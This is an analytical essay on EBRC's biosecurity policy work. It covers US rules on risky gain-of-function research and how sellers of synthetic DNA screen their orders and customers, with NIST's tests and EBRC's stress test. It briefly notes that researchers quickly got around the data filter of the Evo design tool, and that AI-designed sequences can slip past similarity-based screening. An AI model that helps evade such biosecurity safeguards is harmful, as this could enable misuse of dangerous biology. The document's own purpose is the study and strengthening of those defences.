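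EBRC welcomed the administration's commitment to research and security, but found the order's definition hard to interpret. EBRC's *DGOF Research elements of EO 14292* (2025), published that July, identified three conditions in it:

- The research enhances an agent's ability to cause disease or spread.
- It could have significant consequences for society.
- It seeks or achieves one of seven listed outcomes.

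EBRC wanted the new policy to require all three because it feared the rules could otherwise cover low-risk work on home diagnostic tests or crop protection. It suggested replacing the vague phrase about consequences with a list of agents of concern, or with the containment level a pathogen requires.

This is in tension with EBRC's general view that lists work badly for new risks. A reasonable defense is that scientists who could lose their funding need to know in advance what the rules forbid. But a list could still miss a dangerous new construct.

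In 2023, EBRC told the government that it might be reasonable to end blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance, provided there was a faster process for emergencies. In 2025, it asked for explicit exemptions for surveillance, diagnostics and vaccine work. The change makes sense because losing an exemption in 2023 meant going through a review, while under the new order it could mean losing the funding.

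EBRC acknowledged in 2023 that researchers want to avoid delays, and that this can affect their judgment of whether their own work needs review. Its members couldn't agree on how many agents the rules should cover. Some wanted no change, and others wanted to include all highly transmissible viruses. They did agree that institutions needed enough staff and clear examples.

The White House approved the new policy on July 20, 2026. It meets some of EBRC's requests:

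| EBRC's request in July 2025 | The July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Require all three conditions and define them narrowly | Requires a listed outcome and possible significant harm to society, but a "substantial risk" of the outcome is enough, and harm includes trade losses |
| Leave out computational work for the time being | Doesn't prohibit purely computational work, unless it involves a country, institution or person "of concern" |
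| Exempt surveillance, diagnostics and vaccine development | Allows development of essential medical products and countermeasures, but has no separate exemption for surveillance |
| Use expert panels free from political influence | Creates one review body of officials and experts, who must have no conflicts of interest |
| Let researchers and institutions appeal | Describes no appeal process |
| Match penalties to the seriousness of the violation | Allows agencies to withdraw funding and bar violators from federal life-science money for up to five years |

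The U.S. Government policy allows agencies to punish researchers who fail to recognize and report dangerous results they didn't anticipate, though the penalty can be milder than the maximum. EBRC had wanted to hold people responsible for what they understood at the time. Fear of punishment could make researchers more careful, or it could make them avoid useful work on pathogens, as EBRC warned in 2023.

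Under the new system, the lead researcher first states in writing whether a project meets the definitions. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution assess its risks and benefits. Before an agency funds a project that might produce dangerous gain-of-function results, the national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers report no concern, which is a useful check on the self-interest that EBRC described.

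Institutions that receive federal life-science money must also report potentially dangerous projects that they fund from other sources. Companies and institutions that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures, although the government plans to explore rules for them.

Scientists' reactions were mixed. The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, promises "a single, clear standard", but SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter regulation thought the wording too vague. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said the policy's broad categories could impede work on infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight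 of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

The policy is taking effect in stages. One passage sets a deadline of November 17, 2026 for agencies to issue guidance, but another sets it at January 16, 2027. Institutions also have until the January date to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and the review system is in place. According to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, projects that NIH already identified as potentially dangerous stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements.

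The policy also bars federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern and requires a risk assessment for some work elsewhere. EBRC had warned that cutting off partners in places where new diseases are likely to emerge could weaken early warning of outbreaks. It preferred to help those countries improve their safety and security. EBRC also has a project supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons.

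EBRC's request to exclude computational work deserves more scrutiny than the rest. In 2023, EBRC argued that rules about pathogens were the wrong place to regulate software, which anyone anywhere can develop, and that the same tools help companies screen DNA orders. It suggested handling the risks through something like the Biosafety and Biosecurity Innovation Initiative, but the executive order behind that initiative was no longer in force when EBRC asked for the exclusion in July 2025.

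The evidence for treating computational work as low-risk is also getting old. In December 2024, EBRC cited a RAND study as showing that language models didn't yet seem to help much with misusing biology, and called for continued testing. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the study is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Researchers got around Evo's data filter quickly, which is a reason for caution about biological design tools.

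Two months after EBRC asked for the exclusion, Rivera recommended a narrow exception. Under this proposal, the White House would define a small class of computational pathogen research, and federally funded projects in that class would need a review before funding and tests before release. The two positions are compatible if the exclusion was temporary, but the 2026 policy adopted the exclusion without the review. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that a group of federal agencies will monitor the field instead.

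Not banning computational research is sensible, but reviewing the riskiest models would be much less burdensome than a ban. Rivera thought the large majority of current tools probably didn't need managed access, so a well-written definition of the riskiest models should exempt most developers.

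## Buying and selling synthetic DNA safely, and testing the checks

A design can't hurt anyone until it is made into physical material. Biologists often take that step by ordering DNA or RNA online from companies called providers. Short pieces can arrive within a day in many parts of the world, and a gene-length piece takes about a week.

When a customer orders synthetic DNA, the provider can find out what they want and why. Checking orders is also practical because there are far fewer providers than laboratories. The five companies that formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on common checks then had most of the world's capacity for making genes.

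In synthesis screening, a provider checks orders for sequences of concern, meaning DNA or RNA sequences that should prompt a closer look at the customer before the sale. Scientists need some of these sequences to develop vaccines, tests and treatments, so a provider can't refuse every order for them.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a vaccine laboratory wants to test a prediction from Ariana's flu model and orders a gene from a dangerous flu virus. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, set out the steps that EBRC thinks a provider should follow:

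1. **Identity.** The provider verifies a new customer's identity and checks the customer's name, institution and country against lists of parties it may not sell to. It checks the lists again if the last check was more than three months ago. A match ends the order.
2. **Declaration.** The provider asks whether the order contains a sequence of concern, and whether the customer is the person who will use it. The vaccine laboratory answers yes to both and attaches evidence about its work.
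3. **Sequence check.** The provider's software compares the order with known sequences of concern.
4. **Legitimacy.** The provider looks for evidence that the laboratory and its institution have a good reason to want this particular sequence. This could include registration with the federal program for dangerous agents, the institution's approval of the project, or a record of publications. The provider also checks that the delivery address suits the order.
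5. **Decision.** If the provider can't establish legitimacy, it refuses the order.
6. **Report.** The provider tells the FBI about a refused order if follow-up hasn't resolved its concerns and it has reason to believe the customer may break the law, deliberately or not.

Dishonest customers can lie in the declaration at the second step, so the sequence check is there to guard against them. The declaration mostly helps honest customers, who get their DNA sooner if they send the evidence early.

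Mackelprang requires both conditions for reporting, while HHS's 2023 guidance advised providers to contact the authorities if either applied. The narrower rule should spare the FBI some trivial cases, but it leaves more to companies' judgment. EBRC has heard that their reporting practices already vary widely. Some worry that a reputation for calling the FBI would drive away legitimate customers. A provider that is unsure can discuss an order with the FBI's local coordinator for weapons of mass destruction without naming the customer.

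### The duties on each side

The researcher's duties are fairly light:

- Buy from providers that screen, especially when spending federal money.
- Declare a sequence of concern when ordering it, and supply evidence of a legitimate use and a contact responsible for biosafety.
- Pass the material on only to people with a verified, legitimate use for it, and keep a record. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the preparedness office at HHS, applies this to transfers between laboratories as well as to sales.
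- If a laboratory shares one account, its head should be able to identify who placed each order.

The provider must run the checks, refuse orders it can't justify, report the worrying ones, keep records, and protect its customers' data and its own list of sequences of concern. Central university facilities that make DNA for their own scientists also count as providers, though participants in EBRC's workshops warned that some might not know it.

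### What EBRC learned from the NIST project

EBRC developed much of this advice in its project with NIST. According to *Enabling Quality, Measurable Synthetic DNA Sequence Screening*, the project aimed to work out what a database of sequences of concern should look like, help develop a test of screening systems, and advise on putting new rules into practice. EBRC held six two-hour online workshops between April and August 2024, then a two-day meeting in Bethesda, Maryland, in September. Providers, developers of screening software, researchers, officials and security specialists took part.

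The results appeared the following January in EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025). One problem was that the government defined sequences of concern using lists of regulated organisms and toxins. EBRC thought this was probably good enough for viruses, but listed bacteria have many ordinary genes that keep the cell alive and pose no hazard. Flagging those genes wastes the time of the staff who follow up. The definition also misses some harmful sequences because they come from organisms that aren't listed.

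Participants preferred to judge a sequence by what it does. When 40 of them rated nine considerations from 1 to 5, the scale of harm averaged 4.4 and the type of harm 4.3, while a sequence's usefulness in biotechnology averaged 3.0. But they didn't agree on how to combine the considerations into a decision, and EBRC doubted that everyone would ever agree about every sequence.

Some participants wanted a single shared database, which would make providers' decisions more consistent. Others asked who would decide what went in, who would pay to keep it current, and who could see it. Small providers would get little use from a database that only a few people could open, but an open one could serve as a guide to dangerous sequences. Software developers had also spent years building their own databases and were unlikely to abandon them. Participants decided to develop shared criteria first, hoping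 the separate databases would become more alike.

EBRC also found that providers had no standard way to measure how well their screening worked. NIST had started to build a test. The first version showed that the definition of a sequence of concern was unclear, because NIST expected the software to flag some sequences that its developers had deliberately cleared as harmless. The second version had 1,000 sequences, half clearly of concern and half clearly not.

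NIST's researchers proposed that a system should pass if it gets at least 75% of all answers right and catches at least 95% of the sequences of concern. On the full set, a provider that barely passed could miss 25 of the 500 sequences of concern and wrongly flag 225 of the 500 harmless ones. It makes sense to be stricter about misses, since a miss could do far more harm than a false alarm, which usually takes up some staff time. All the developers who tried a sample of the second version passed. Because the test avoids difficult cases, a pass shows only that a system meets a minimum standard.

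The last major problem was that AI biological design tools can produce sequences that differ from natural ones but may do the same thing, while most screening software looks for similarity to known sequences. EBRC described an experiment by Wittmann and colleagues, who gave AI-designed variants to several software developers. The systems varied in how many variants they detected, and detection improved after some developers updated their software. The researchers didn't make the variants in a laboratory, so they couldn't confirm which ones would work.

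That experiment dates from 2024, and design tools have improved since. EBRC was right to recommend repeating such tests indefinitely.

The companies had a large part in the project, whose planning committee included James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, Kevin Flyangolts of the screening company Aclid, and several government officials. No workshop participant objected to NIST's passing marks. Industry agreement makes it more likely that providers will use the test, but it is weak evidence that the marks are high enough.

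### Three ways to judge a provider

In the June 2025 paper, Mackelprang compared three methods of checking providers from outside:

| Method | How it works | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency test | An assessor sends the provider a set of sequences and grades its answers | Whether the provider can recognize sequences of concern to a set standard | How it treats real orders, follows up and reports |
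| Audit | An outside examiner inspects the provider's systems, procedures and records | Every part of screening, including record-keeping and cybersecurity | Anything the provider's records omit or get wrong |
| Stress test | A third party places orders through normal channels | How the provider performs in realistic conditions, and whether it improves | The provider's internal reasoning, and its record-keeping |

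Proficiency tests are the easiest to introduce, but providers know they are being tested. Audits work well in other industries, but they can be expensive, and companies may not want to show confidential records to an outsider. Stress tests most directly check whether a provider would sell to the wrong person, but the results can be hard to interpret. A provider that ships an order without asking questions may have missed the problem, or it may have noticed it and found a good explanation in public information.

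Mackelprang proposed a two-tier system. Under the first tier, people with federal grants would buy only from providers that had passed an independent test of sequence screening. Under the second, those providers would also have to declare publicly that they followed the recommended practices on customer checks, follow-up, reporting, records and cybersecurity. EBRC wanted both tiers in place by January 1, 2026, or by April if necessary.

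The reason for the split was that nobody can fairly grade a provider without a clear standard, and only sequence screening had one. EBRC wanted NIST and others to spend the next year developing standards for checking customers.

This was a reasonable temporary arrangement, but it relied on providers' own declarations for the hardest part of screening, which is checking customers. A provider could recognize every sequence of concern and still be careless about who received them. EBRC had observed in January that companies find it difficult to see their own weaknesses, which is a good reason not to rely on declarations for long.

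### EBRC's stress test

EBRC's own stress test was meant to cover the parts of screening that a proficiency test can't. EBRC planned to design it after consulting providers, law enforcement, national security agencies and biosecurity experts. A team of engineering biologists or virologists would then prepare orders that varied in customer profile and sequence risk, and place them through each company's usual process.

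The plan aimed to measure how widely companies screen, find those that need help, identify where their practices differ most, and find sequences that should raise concern but don't. EBRC intended to use an anonymized report to brief those who could fix the weaknesses.

Setting up realistic customers for such a test takes work, and a provider that does its job well may report one of them to the FBI. Mackelprang therefore asked for assurances from the FBI that would protect participants and avoid wasting agents' time.

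In June 2025, Mackelprang wrote that the test was under way and that early results would come soon. EBRC's project page still listed no results in August 2026. Some delay is understandable, since a careless report could show people where to order dangerous DNA.

That risk is also a better reason for anonymity than the companies' comfort. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funded the test. One goal is that public information should not let a bad actor easily identify which providers might fill an order. Others are for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. But funders and officials can't judge progress toward those goals without results, so EBRC should at least publish overall figures once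 it is safe.

### From a promise to a verified check

US policy has slowly moved in EBRC's direction. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) recommended that providers screen their sales. It also gave them a financial reason to do so, because researchers with federal life-science funding were supposed to buy only from providers that attested to following it. Providers made these attestations themselves, and the government didn't expect customers to verify them. By December 20, 2024, a list at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had 12 attestations.

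Executive Order 14292, the May 2025 order on gain-of-function research, also told agencies to revise or replace the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Under the new policy, people with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from "Adherent Suppliers". HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will keep a public list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. To qualify, a supplier must screen its orders with a system that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, up from the earlier minimum of three.

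The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and run adversarial tests of the screening systems and the suppliers. Testing suppliers matters because a company can change the settings on good software, as participants in EBRC's workshops had pointed out. The policy is stronger here than EBRC's two-tier proposal, which would have relied on a declaration for everything except sequence screening.

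A violation of the policy can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities will probably want to block purchases from suppliers that aren't on the list, rather than rely on each laboratory to check. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

### Cost, burden and the customers nobody has to check

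Thorough screening reduces what a company earns on each order and may annoy its customers. EBRC acknowledged this, and thought common standards would help because customers would come to expect the same questions from every provider. A purchasing rule helps more, since a provider that skips the checks loses its federally funded customers. But NTI points out that a company with only private customers still has little reason to pay for screening.

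Some of the burden will fall on universities. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, 王 (2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but expected it to add a lot of work for biosafety officers.

EBRC's workshops produced two ideas for reducing that work. Providers could ask for less evidence when a sequence is less dangerous, or a trusted third party could approve regular buyers in advance and give them a certificate to show any provider. Some participants objected that certificate holders would become targets for phishing and that the system could favor well-funded laboratories. The first idea seems the better place to start, though it depends on an agreed ranking of sequences by danger, which doesn't yet exist.

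NIST may not have the money for its new duties. Funding for its earlier pilot was due to run out in fiscal year 2025, and a 2024 bill that would have authorized $5 million a year through 2029 did not pass. The new policy makes NIST's work subject to available funding. Drew Endy, who took over Synberc's security research from Rabinow, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but told *Science* that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and that its funding was uncertain.

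The largest gap is that the policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Esvelt hopes providers will find it simpler to screen everyone, but nothing requires them to, and a later administration could revise the policy. NTI therefore wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, into a law that covers every supplier selling to US or foreign customers. The Department of Commerce would write the rules and NIST would test the screening systems.

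Major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market, unsurprisingly, since it would impose the same costs on their less careful competitors. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the issue's momentum partly to industry support and bipartisan agreement, but warns of gridlock in Congress and of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules.

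Even a complete US law would not cover sales in other countries. EBRC's *Building International Best Practices For Robust Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes a project to get providers, governments and researchers in different countries to agree on how to check orders and customers. EBRC planned in-person and online workshops, and an informal international group to keep the advice current.

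This kind of agreement is voluntary, so it will probably work best alongside commercial pressure. Hopkins suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. The 12 attestations on the Johns Hopkins list in 2024 offer a little evidence for this, since they came from providers in four countries.
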